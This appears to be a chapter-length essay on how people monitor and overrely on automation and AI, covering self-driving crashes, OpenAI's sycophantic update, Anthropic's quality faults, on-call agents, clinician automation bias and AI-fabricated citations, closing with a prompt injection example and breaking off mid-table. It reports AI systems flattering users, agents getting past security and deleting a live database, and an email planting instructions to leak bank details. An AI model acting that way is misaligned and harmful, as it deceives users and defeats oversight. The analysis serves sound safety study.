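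Participants in the 1993 experiment monitored automation well when they had nothing else to do, which suggests that the NTSB's statement that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures is too general. The driver in Tempe had little else to do, apart from occasionally noting events on the tablet, but she gave herself a second task. Any job of watching a reliable machine has this problem, because the conditions in which people watch well also bore them enough that they look for something else to do.

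Uber failed to monitor the driver. The camera recorded where she looked, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed hers before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Because it checked so rarely, Uber should have suspected that many more drivers were doing the same.

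Uber had removed other protections. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in each car to record events. Uber moved that work to the tablet and the remaining driver, which let it put more cars on the road. It also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the braking on. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a closed-course test by the British organisation Thatcham Research produced a similar result.

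Uber knew that people crossed roads outside crosswalks. Its training course had drivers practise with motorised dummies that did so, and drivers said they met such pedestrians routinely. The software's designers had left this hazard to the driver, a pattern Bainbridge had described 35 years earlier. That could have been reasonable for an experimental system, but it made the car's safety depend on the driver's attention, which the company recorded but did not check.

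Either an attentive driver or better software would probably have prevented the collision. In Uber's simulation, a software version from six months later began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla customers who use Autopilot must watch the road constantly while it steers and controls speed, but they have no employer to supervise them. The NTSB cites its earlier investigations of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. In both, it found that driver inattention and overreliance on the automation were part of the probable cause.

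In the Williston crash, where Autopilot failed to recognise the white trailer, the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, according to Kahn and colleagues. The car was monitoring whether his hands were on the wheel, which is some evidence that a driver is ready to steer, but a driver holding the wheel may still be looking at a phone. In 2017, after this crash, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers find more effective ways to sense whether drivers were engaged.

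Tesla also had an internal warning in its then president's email about missing his exits. He was one driver and came to no harm, but he knew the product better than almost any customer and still stopped watching. That should have made the company doubt that telling drivers to pay attention would be enough.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later examined nearly 1,000 crashes in which Autopilot had reportedly been in use. As Kahn and colleagues recount, the agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a role. It concluded that the design was "not sufficient to maintain drivers' engagement". These figures show that distraction was common enough for a manufacturer to expect it. Judging whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving would also require the distance driven with and without it.

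Some of the new safety features in Tesla's December 2023 recall update were optional. In April 2024, NHTSA opened another investigation, which covered the steering feature and whether the recall update worked. Judging this requires data on whether drivers looked at the road more after the update, which a count of delivered updates does not provide.

Uber and Tesla both relied on drivers to pay attention but failed to monitor that attention well. Uber recorded its drivers but seldom reviewed the recordings, while Tesla based its alerts on a poor measure of attention. Counting a user's approvals of an agent's actions is a similar measure, because the user can keep clicking "approve" after they stop paying attention.

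### OpenAI's April 2025 update

A company that runs a chatbot has far too many conversations to watch directly, so it depends on tests before release and measurements afterwards. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

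OpenAI's automated tests of the update's ability and behaviour generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some experienced staff who talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about tone and style, and they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the favourable test results and released the update.

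OpenAI's release process did not test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time and the company was researching related problems.

The A/B test could not fill this gap because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sycophancy improves. The update had also added those ratings as a new reward in training, which makes a model more likely to give answers that users rate highly. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. If training teaches a model to please users, a test of whether users are pleased is not an independent check.

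Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over its testers. This is partly right, and OpenAI also says it should have paid closer attention to the testers. But a company that cancelled every release that felt odd to someone might never update anything, so a vague feeling is a good reason to delay a release but a weak one to cancel it. A few more days would have let the testers work out what was bothering them and build a test for it.

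Monitoring after release worked much better. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Even so, the exposure was large, since 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

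Pre-release tests predict behaviour in service even less reliably when a model suspects it is being tested. Monitoring after release may not make up for this. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Anthropic's quality faults in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI noticed its problem within days, partly because the same change had reached all of ChatGPT's GPT-4o users at about the same time. Faults that affect a few users in different ways are harder to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. They were errors in the systems that run the models and deliver their answers, not in the models' training.

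The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of that model's requests, but a routine change on 29 August in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The errors were unevenly spread because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones in the conversation tended to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted, while others saw nothing unusual.

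The two other faults began in late August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other could make a model drop the most probable next word from consideration. Anthropic had seen a similar symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. This exposed a deeper bug, a latent condition that the workaround had been hiding.

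Users began to complain in early August. According to Anthropic, these complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late August. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault appeared, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), recorded that the company had identified the causes and deployed mitigations for each.

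Tests could easily miss the first fault. Suppose, using invented success rates, that a model normally answers 90% of test questions correctly, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average falls from 90% to 89.76%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves the score by about one percentage point, so nobody would notice the drop. If 16% were misrouted, the average would fall to 85.2%, which the test should reveal. But this assumes that test questions go through the same faulty routing as customers' requests. Anthropic said afterwards that it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems, which suggests that its earlier tests did not fully cover them.

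Anthropic gives two further reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can succeed despite worse output along the way. The company's privacy rules also limit when engineers may read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. These limits protect users' privacy, but they made it harder to find examples of the faults.

Anthropic discounted the complaints. It knew they were increasing but had no clear way to link them to particular changes. When they rose sharply on 29 August, it did not immediately connect them with the traffic change made the same day. A list of recent changes beside a graph of complaints might have suggested the connection, although the graph would have been confusing because the faults differed between models and platforms.

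OpenAI gave user feedback too much weight and Anthropic gave it too little, so the cases don't support a simple rule about listening to users. The type of feedback matters. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, but the answer may still be bad for them. A report that the model has started writing Thai in the middle of an English sentence describes a specific fault that an engineer can look for.

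Similar problems returned in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the new complaints to three changes in the products built around the models. In one, Anthropic chose to make the model reason less by default so that it would respond faster, then reversed the change after users objected. That was more a poor trade-off than a monitoring failure, and the other two changes are better examples of weak monitoring.

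On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change meant to delete a model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete the reasoning again at every later turn, so the model increasingly lacked a record of why it was doing things. The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce, and the company needed more than a week to find the cause. In April, an instruction to write shorter answers passed weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed that it lowered performance by 3% on one evaluation.

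Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public. When staff test a product, even attentive employees can miss a fault if their version doesn't have it. The faults in 2025 were in a different part of the system, so the recurrence does not show that the company ignored its lessons from that year. But in both years it initially found complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, which suggests that small declines in quality remain hard to detect, even for the model's maker.

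### AI agents as first responders to outages

If people are bad at noticing weak signals, an AI agent might do better. Software companies usually keep an engineer on call to respond to alarms at any hour. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should take over this role and call a person only when they cannot solve a problem. Tane is building a product for this purpose, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

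Tane's main point is that monitoring is limited by engineers' attention. Because an alarm may wake an engineer at night, companies set alarms only for fairly serious problems. They ignore small changes, such as a 3% slowdown in the slowest responses, until these turn into outages. An agent could investigate every small change at little cost, running thousands of checks where a team now runs fifty. Such checks might catch weak signals like the first of Anthropic's 2025 faults, which affected 0.8% of requests. Tane also wants the agent to write the repair and present the evidence, so that the engineer only has to accept or reject the repair, but that decision could become as automatic as any other approval.

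Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to handle many problems successfully. He worries that when they can't handle one, they may keep trying to repair the system and make things worse, rather than call a person as Tane assumes. When people finally get involved, they will face both the original fault, which was already too complex for the agents, and the effects of every failed repair. They might also have to fight agents that are still making changes.

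He bases this on two general arguments. The first is that a system that controls many different situations must be complex, which makes it harder for people to predict. The second is that AI agents are unpredictable in an unfamiliar way. He points to incidents at OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, where agents pursued their goals in ways that would seem unreasonable from a colleague, such as exploiting unknown software flaws to get past security. He expects more capable models to be harder to understand, because greater ability need not make them behave more like people.

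The disagreement depends largely on whether an agent can recognise that a problem is beyond it. Two earlier accidents give some reason to doubt that it can. At Amazon, an engineer had Kiro fix a bug, and the repair caused a 13-hour outage. The PocketOS agent deleted the live database while trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials. In both cases the agent attempted a destructive repair when it should have stopped and asked for help. However, neither agent was responding to an outage, and two accidents don't show how often agents ask for help when they should.

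The best available account of agents on call is *Claude on call*, from Anthropic, which sells such agents. It describes how Claude responds to failures in the systems that build and test the company's software. Half of Claude's first analyses appear within about 14 minutes of the start of an incident, and the quickest have identified the cause within four. One engineer describes being told at 10 p.m. that about 44 tests had stopped running. Claude traced this to a setting that someone had changed that morning, a colleague reversed the change, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

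This supports using agents for diagnosis more than for unsupervised repair. In that example a person made the change, and Anthropic says an engineer usually reviews Claude's code fixes before they take effect. A separate agent does adjust the rollout of new features automatically. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's first diagnosis is sometimes wrong but does not say how often. Failures in build and test systems are also less urgent than outages visible to customers.

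In Anthropic's arrangement, Claude also decides which alarms can wait until morning. If it wakes an engineer unnecessarily, the engineer will notice, but if it wrongly dismisses an alarm, the team may not find out until the fault has grown. An organisation can measure how often Claude wrongly dismisses alarms by having a person regularly investigate a random sample of the dismissed ones.

Tane suggests a trial that would provide some of this evidence. A team lets an agent read its logs, has it analyse the noisiest alarm for two weeks, and counts how often an engineer reaches a conclusion that the agent missed. This is a sensible test for common problems, but it would provide very little evidence about Hochstein's scenario. If a sufficiently complex outage happens once a year, a two-week trial has about a 4% chance of including one.

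*The Ironies of AI²* (Reed, 2026), a conference talk, extends Bainbridge's argument to the engineers who still handle software incidents. If agents resolve all routine outages, engineers will get less practice at diagnosing them and will know less about how the system normally behaves. They will see only the outages that the agents could not resolve, often after the agents have changed the system. Engineers who are woken less often will be better rested but may take longer to work out what has happened.

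## User trust and overreliance

A user can read a model's answer carefully and still be wrong to rely on it. A solicitor who reads every line of a draft may not notice that a cited case is fabricated, because it looks like a real one. The solicitor needs a reason to doubt the draft and look the case up, since closer reading would not reveal the error.

### Trust, reliance and overreliance

In their 2004 review of trust in automation, Lee and See define *trust* as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. *Reliance* is an action, such as sending a letter that a model drafted. It becomes overreliance when it exceeds what the system's accuracy justifies.

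Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. For example, a translator with a noon deadline may use a program's text despite distrusting it, while a pharmacist may recalculate every dose from a program she trusts because the hospital requires it.

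*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, measured trust in recommendations separately from acceptance of them. Participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average than correct ones, but they still accepted half of the incorrect ones. Measuring trust alone would have understated their overreliance.

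Accepting a wrong answer is not always overreliance, although Ibrahim and colleagues include any acceptance of incorrect output in their definition. By that standard, a driver who follows a route planner into an unreported road closure has overrelied on it, even if the planner is right 999 times in 1,000 and the driver's own guesses are much worse. Under the definition based on accuracy, relying on the planner was reasonable and the result was bad luck. Counting accepted errors in an experiment therefore measures harm, but showing overreliance also requires a comparison with what people would have done otherwise.

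Lee and See distinguish the *calibration* of trust from its *resolution*. Calibration is how well a person's trust matches the system's ability, and resolution is how closely trust follows differences in that ability. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about tax rates and 50% of questions about tax treaties. If an accountant expects 70% on both and asks about each equally often, her trust is right on average but has no resolution. She will check too many answers about rates and too few about treaties.

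### Wrong suggestions and missing warnings

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, a person acts on a machine's wrong suggestion, such as when a clerk rejects a genuine taxi receipt because the software marked it as suspicious. In an *omission error*, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, such as when a clerk approves a forged hotel bill because the software did not mark it.

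Wrong AI suggestions can lead trained people to make mistakes they would normally avoid. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

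| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection here, though it does not seem to protect against the low-prevalence effect. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of many such studies, also found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

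The size of the effect in ordinary work is uncertain. It may be smaller there, because no patient depended on the radiologists' answers, and *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, suggests that people agree with an AI more readily when mistakes have no consequences. It could also be larger, because the suggestions were wrong so often that an attentive radiologist had a chance to become suspicious, and a more accurate product would not offer that chance.

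It is also unclear how much overreliance is specific to machines. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which doctors given inaccurate advice on chest X-rays performed about 40% worse than those given accurate advice. The gap was similar whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human colleague. People may defer to plausible advisers of either kind. If so, AI makes the problem bigger mainly because a model can advise on every case, while a colleague has time for only a few.

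Shin's own experiments tested what models leave out of their answers. He wrote 64 short radiology cases, each with a lung nodule (a small growth) and an unrelated emergency, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. When he asked four models for all significant findings, they reported the emergency almost every time. He then asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, an ordinary request, and finally for a report on the nodule alone.

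| Model | Reported the emergency when asked for a nodule work-up | Reported it when told to mention only the nodule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% |

The last column is less troubling than the one before it because it shows models following an explicit order. A doctor who asks for a work-up of a nodule has not asked the model to leave out a collapsed lung. GPT-4o completed the work-up in 88% of cases and omitted the emergency in 80%, so most readers would have received a competent answer with no sign that anything was missing.

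More capable models did not reliably avoid the problem. In a smaller test of 24 cases, GPT-5 never reported the emergency under either narrow instruction, although only nine of its answers to the work-up request could be compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it 83% to 96% of the time, even when Shin told it that mentioning other findings would count as failure. Since one model usually reported the emergency, the omission is not inevitable, and training probably plays a part.

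Shin built the cases from templates. Two AI models judged the answers, and one of them was also a test subject. Replacing its judgements of its own answers did not change the main results. The experiment shows that a model can stay silent about an emergency, but no doctors took part, so it does not measure how often a doctor would notice the emergency unaided.

### Doctors who received faulty advice

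*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial of how wrong advice affects people who have learned about its risks. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a course on AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the group given error-free advice.

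Neither the course nor the freedom to ignore the advice fully protected these physicians. The comparison group received error-free advice, so the trial cannot show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have without AI.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compares doctors' diagnoses with and without an assistant that listened to the consultation and suggested diagnoses. When the assistant was wrong, 29 of 51 diagnoses (57%) matched its error. Doctors without the assistant gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). At that rate, about 21 of the 51 diagnoses would have been wrong anyway, so the assistant may account for about eight of the 29 errors. The difference could also be due to chance (P = .09). Some cases are hard for both doctors and models, and without the unassisted group, all 29 errors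 would have seemed to come from the assistant.

### What raises trust without raising accuracy

People usually cannot see how confident a model is, so they judge from its prose. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well this works. In their study, 301 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer.

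They scored both on how well each separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
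| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability that did not reach the reader. In Lee and See's terms, people's trust had poor resolution. It was also too high on the multiple-choice questions. The excess depends partly on the choice of questions, because the researchers included many that were difficult for the models, which got only about half of them right. People used to better performance could easily expect too much.

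In a further experiment, the researchers varied the length and tone of the explanations. People were less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" and more confident in those that began "I am sure", although the researchers had set the tone without regard to accuracy. Longer explanations also raised confidence (for GPT-3.5, the median was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones), but they did not help people judge the answers. People distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly less well with long explanations (0.54) than with a statement of confidence without reasons (0.57), although the difference was not reliable.

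Length and tone are easier to test than fluency. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly. A direct test would need to give people the same claims in both clumsy and polished prose.

These participants trusted the model too much, but they knew too little about the subjects to do better alone. On the multiple-choice questions they also gave their own answers, 82% of which matched the model's. When the two differed, the participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. The same misplaced trust would be more harmful in someone who could have asked an expert or left the question open.

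#### Citations

Cited sources let readers check a model's answer, and doctors ask for them. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) reports that physicians are unlikely to adopt a model's conclusion in a high-risk case without a transparent justification. But a citation can also persuade readers to accept a wrong conclusion. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found this with 46 physicians working in dermatology.

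Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each one, they saw an answer and its sources from an AI system called CORA, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

Most of the harmful changes occurred when physicians thought the sources supported CORA. In 48 decisions, a physician had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for CORA in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source supported it.

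The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the result is a correlation. A physician who already doubted an answer might have read a vague source more generously. The numbers are also small. Still, the result is a warning about the common habit of checking only that a source exists, which rules out fabrication but doesn't establish that the source supports the claim.

#### Agreement

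Sycophantic answers gain users' trust by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In one of the paper's two experiments, which had 1,604 participants in total, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

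As with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, users may prefer answers that serve them worse, which gives developers a bad incentive. What people said about a conflict shortly after a chat may not match what they later did, and nobody can score advice on a quarrel as right or wrong, as they could a diagnosis.

In professional work, it can be harder to recognise when a model is agreeing with the user. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a model can absorb a diagnosis the clinician has suggested and return it as though it had reached it independently. A doctor who types "probably migraine" and finds migraine at the top of the model's list may think that two independent judgements agree, when the model has partly repeated the doctor's own.

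#### Past success

A good record is a legitimate reason for trust if the next task resembles the earlier ones. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to establish such a record, but every radiologist saw them, so the experiment cannot show how much effect they had. Users often can't tell when a task has changed in a way that affects the model's performance. For example, naming software packages and citing academic papers both require producing names from memory, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 did well at the first and badly at the second.

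### Fabricated court citations

Lawyers who file briefs citing invented cases are the best-documented example of users who did not check AI output. In 2023, Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for legal research in a client's injury suit against the airline Avianca. The resulting brief cited six decisions that did not exist. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases and told the court. Ibrahim and colleagues use the incident to show that skilled professionals also overrely on AI.

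Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was. This is a common mistake, because asking the same model again feels like a second check. Both answers come from the same source, and a model that has just produced a convincing case name is likely to confirm that the case exists. Looking the name up in a legal database would have been an independent check. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000, largely because they kept defending the cases after others questioned them.

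Publicity did not stop people from submitting AI-fabricated material to courts. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. It contained more than 500 cases by November 2025 and passed 1,000 in 2026. Many involve people who represent themselves and may not know how to look up a case, but others involve lawyers, who know how and have a professional duty to do it.

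Like other incident records, the database cannot show how often AI users fail to check its output, because it leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed or that a lawyer removed before filing. Its growth could reflect more use of AI, more vigilant judges and opponents, or both.

These errors are unusually easy to detect. Confirming that a case exists takes a minute or two, so a heavy workload is a weak excuse for not checking. In court, the opposing side also has a strong reason to check, which readers of an internal company memo lack.

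### How false output loses its origin

When a user pastes a chatbot's answer into a report, the answer loses its *provenance*, the record of where it came from and whether a person checked it. The user knows it came from a chatbot, but the next reader sees a colleague's name and the organisation's usual layout.

Each reader may then assume that an earlier reader checked the claims. Suppose four people read a report containing a false claim before anyone acts on it. If each has a 50% chance of catching the claim, independently of the others, it gets past all four with a probability of 0.5^4, or about 6%. If each relies on the others and has only a 10% chance of catching it, the probability rises to 0.9^4, or about 66%. Even ten such readers would all miss it about 35% of the time. A long list of approvals can therefore make a false claim seem more authoritative without adding much scrutiny.

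#### Deloitte's report

Deloitte's A$440,000 report, published in July 2025, reviewed an Australian government system that penalises welfare recipients who fail to meet their obligations. Deloitte and the department that commissioned the report both had the chance to check its references, but it was Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, who noticed a problem with them. He saw a book attributed to a colleague that he had never heard of and that was outside her field.

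Rudge recognised the error because he knew the people cited. A civil servant without that knowledge would have seen a plausible title by a real professor in a report from a large consulting firm. The report's first version did not disclose that Deloitte had used AI, so the department had less reason to look for this kind of error.

A corrected version in October disclosed the use of GPT-4o and listed 127 references, down from 141. Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but if Deloitte reached its conclusions from other evidence, the false references contributed nothing to the analysis and still misled readers about how much support the conclusions had.

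#### West Midlands Police

In October 2025, a safety group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence report had mentioned a previous match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that never took place.

The force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, told members of Parliament that his force did not use AI and that the false match came from an ordinary web search. In January 2026 he wrote to correct this, saying he had only just found out that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. By then the claim had passed from an officer to the intelligence report and the safety group.

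The fabricated match was probably not decisive. The police inspectorate found several other inaccuracies in the force's work, including exaggerated accounts of violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, and concluded that the work was influenced by confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence that fits an existing view. The safety group might have barred the supporters without the false match, so the ban may not pass the test for a combined failure. The false entry in the report does pass it, because anyone could have found the error by checking West Ham's fixtures. The error may have escaped notice because it fitted what the force already believed, although no public account establishes what the officer had asked Copilot.

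#### The Chinese ship

The most dangerous of these cases is also the least certain. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. In a September CNN story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed that the report was false and that the military had made plans to intercept the ship.

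*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of how the error arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also had AI write up the result in the usual layout for such reports, and the document went out to others in the military.

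That second step removed the most obvious signs of where the claim had come from. Schuler recounts that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. An officer who received a chat transcript would probably have asked who had confirmed the claim, but the usual format suggests that an analyst has already weighed the sources.

Officials examined the underlying intelligence shortly before the planned operation, found the error and cancelled the operation. The published accounts don't explain why they looked more closely at that point. They may have done so because the stakes were high, in which case a false report with less serious consequences might have gone unexamined.

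All of this is based on anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the passages where CNN states how many people supported each claim.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four anonymous sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two and one other source |
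| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was actually carrying | CNN could not find out |

Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command had not immediately responded either. The plan's existence is better supported than the claim that it nearly caused a war, which is one person's judgement. The sources may also have had views about the military's use of AI that affected what they emphasised. CNN's story does not identify the chatbot the analyst used or establish whether it invented the nuclear link or misread an ambiguous entry in the manifest.

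People also lose track of where information came from when AI isn't involved. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* states in its summary that a Special Operations Command analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, but in CNN's text, the analyst wrote the report and other officials discovered this. Anyone who read only the summary would wrongly credit the analyst with catching the error.

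AI adds speed and polish. Writing a standard intelligence report by hand takes time, during which the writer might notice a gap in the evidence. The military's arrangements may also have contributed. CNN found that different parts of the US military and intelligence agencies use different AI tools under different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying their output. A reader therefore cannot tell from a report's format alone what checks it has been through.

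### The cost of too little trust

People also reject good advice, a form of disuse known as *algorithm aversion*. Ibrahim and colleagues name distrust after past errors as one cause. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, reports that some clinicians accepted incorrect recommendations, while others dismissed alerts or hesitated to use a system at all. In some studies, trust fell sharply after people saw a system fail, even though it was still performing as well as expected.

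The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study sometimes trusted CORA too little and sometimes too much, and they lost more correct answers through too little trust. In 171 decisions, the physician was initially wrong and CORA was right, and the physician kept the wrong answer in 61 of them. In another 48, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, and the physician switched to CORA's answer in 17. Based on the published figures, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%) and the physicians' final answers were right in 608 (82.6%), so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every CORA answer.

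Telling physicians in a clinic to accept every answer from CORA would be bad advice. A multiple-choice score counts every error equally, but 17 wrong answers about a melanoma could matter more than 61 about mild acne. Nobody would catch the system's worst mistakes, either. The physicians needed better resolution, meaning more willingness to change their minds when CORA was right and less when it was wrong.

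Other studies of doctors also found underuse. *AI Consilium* (2026) recounts a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. The article that describes the nurses' experiment also reports a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied more on correct than on incorrect advice but relied little on AI overall. The dermatologists were specialists judging images in their own field, while the nurses assessed short primary-care cases, so a general claim that clinicians trust AI too much or too little would not fit both groups.

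Telling people to check everything also has a drawback, because checking takes time. *AI Consilium* describes a later randomised trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. Taking longer to make a better decision may be worthwhile in a hospital, but many users adopt AI to finish sooner.

The time needed to check a model's output depends on the kind of error. If an employee has a model summarise a 200-page tender and the summary makes 12 claims with page numbers, she can confirm them in half an hour. To find out whether the summary omitted an important clause, she has to read all 200 pages, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Users therefore have time to check for fabrication almost every time, but they have to decide in advance which documents are important enough to read in full for omissions.

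## Attacks that depend on trust and habit

A reviewer who checks most of a model's output will catch many accidental errors, because these errors aren't deliberately placed and most fall in the part that the reviewer checks. An attacker, however, can choose where to put an error and will prefer the places that people check least.

An average catch rate is a poor guide to protection against an attacker. Suppose an accounts department checks every invoice over €1,000 and one in ten of the smaller ones. If 80% of invoices exceed €1,000, it checks 82% overall and will look at about that share of innocent mistakes. A fraudster who knows the rule bills for €990 and faces a 10% chance of a check. An attacker may not even need to know the rule, because trust and habit are predictable. Few people inspect an official software update, and approval fatigue makes it easier to slip a dangerous request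 through late in a long session.

### Three conditions for prompt injection

A harmful prompt injection usually combines three conditions. The model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, the operator has connected it to private information or powerful tools, and the user assumes that the material it reads is harmless. For example, a letting agent has an AI assistant that can read her mailbox and her tenants' files. She asks it to summarise a new enquiry, which contains a hidden instruction to send the tenants' bank details to a stranger. The model may follow that instruction, although she thinks of the enquiry only as something to read.

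The table removes one condition at a time.

| Condition removed | What the attacker loses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
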